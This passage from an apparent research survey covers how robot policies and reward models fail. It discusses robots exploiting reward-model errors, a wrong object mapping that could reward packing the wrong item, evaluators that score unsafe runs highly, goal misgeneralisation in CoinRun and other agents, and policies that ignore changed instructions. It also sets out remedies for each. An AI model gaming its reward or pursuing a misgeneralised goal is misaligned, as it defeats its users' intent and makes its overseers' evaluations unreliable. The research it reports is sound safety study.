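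The repair in the table's last row requires a simulator. After each run, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer earns little reward because the new images show that drawer in its original position. In the stacking arrangement where training had done harm, the repair eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

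An instruction such as "pack my bag for art class" doesn't name any art supplies, so the list of relevant objects would have to come from the inferred intent. If that intent were too narrow to include clay, the program would put the clay back on the table before scoring, and the robot would learn that packing it earns no reward.

GIFT's mapped reward should be hard to exploit this way when the mapping is right, because moving a distractor earns almost nothing. But if the mapping matches a toothbrush to a paintbrush, packing the toothbrush earns a paintbrush's full score, and training would make the robot pack it more often. Amin and colleagues did not report training a policy on the mapped reward.

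### Unsafe behaviour that looks like progress

A robot can also choose the right object but handle it badly. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot runs. On pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked pairs of runs the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement was 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

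In one run, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some outside it, and two of the models kept raising their scores. *CriticHack* shows robots exploiting errors like these, which Tian and colleagues could not observe because they did not train robots on the scores.

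Some researchers argue that reward models need more examples of real failures. To test this, they added failures to the prompt of one model, which ran on GPT-5. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failed run improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. These failures came from the same tasks as the test, and a robot in a new home would not have such well-matched examples.

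Tian and colleagues also consider having a model estimate its own uncertainty, but they argue that when a model has seen only good runs, it is extremely hard to calibrate how often it wrongly approves a run. They are more open to formal rules that a program can check, such as "the lid never touches the bowl", although writing such rules for every situation in a home has proved difficult.

In their survey, Liang and colleagues recommend that developers first test an evaluator on tasks such as choosing among candidate actions, and leave full policy training until last, because training optimizes against the reward more strongly than other uses do.

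### A policy can keep its old goal

A correct reward may not help if the robot's policy has already learned to pursue something else. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though they needed only half of them.

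Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from losing skill. Their simulated agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. They then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and it kept following even though it could observe its negative rewards. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck would usually earn about zero, so the skilled agent with the wrong goal did worse.

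More varied training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why such levels can still have too little influence on training. Suppose the total reward in each level runs from 0 to 1 and the coin is in an unusual place in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 per level on average, which may be too little for ordinary training to ever correct the behavior.

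Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to have a second program choose the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ignores the coin, these will be the levels where the coin has moved. They proved that an agent within ε of the optimum under this scheme is also within ε of the best result on any mixture of the available levels. Existing algorithms only approximate the scheme, and in simple grid worlds they reduced goal misgeneralisation without always preventing it. The proof also assumes a correct reward in the unusual levels, which a robot that has to infer its reward may not have.

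### Robots that ignore a changed instruction

Policies for real robots have a related problem, although they usually learn from demonstrations rather than a reward. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed an instruction to name a different object in the same scene. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On real robots, the policy π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

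Jiang and colleagues could identify the newly named object from the policies' internal representations with a simple classifier, so the new instruction had reached the policies, but it rarely determined which object the robot picked up. In many robot datasets, each scene always comes with the same task, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to limited variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets.

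One remedy, in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), is to train on scenes where the same instruction requires different actions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and strengthens the instruction's influence by combining the policy's actions with those of a second policy that receives no instruction.

Retraining a policy on an adapted reward may not remove the old goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies agents that learned to reach one coloured shape in small mazes, most of which then learned to reach another. Across more than 100 training histories, agents often still valued features of the first goal after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents also valued the second goal's new feature less. A policy trained on paintbrushes and later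 on clay might likewise keep some preference for brushes, although controlling a robot arm is very different from navigating these mazes.

It is also hard to predict which features will guide an agent's behaviour. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

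### Why planning afresh helps only partly

GIFT and FLEX avoid much of this problem when the robot plans its movements directly from the current reward. Once the mapping equates clay with a paintbrush, the next plan can include packing the clay, because the robot has no trained habit of reaching for brushes.

The protection is weaker when a learned policy proposes the motions, as in UPS. If all ten motions that UPS samples reach for the brush, even a perfect reward can't select one that packs the clay, so the robot has to ask for help.

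Better planning also doesn't correct a wrong reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more accurate model of the environment can make an agent pursue the wrong goal more competently if the reward used in planning is biased. For example, a robot that plans perfectly for "pack painting supplies" will still leave the clay on the table.
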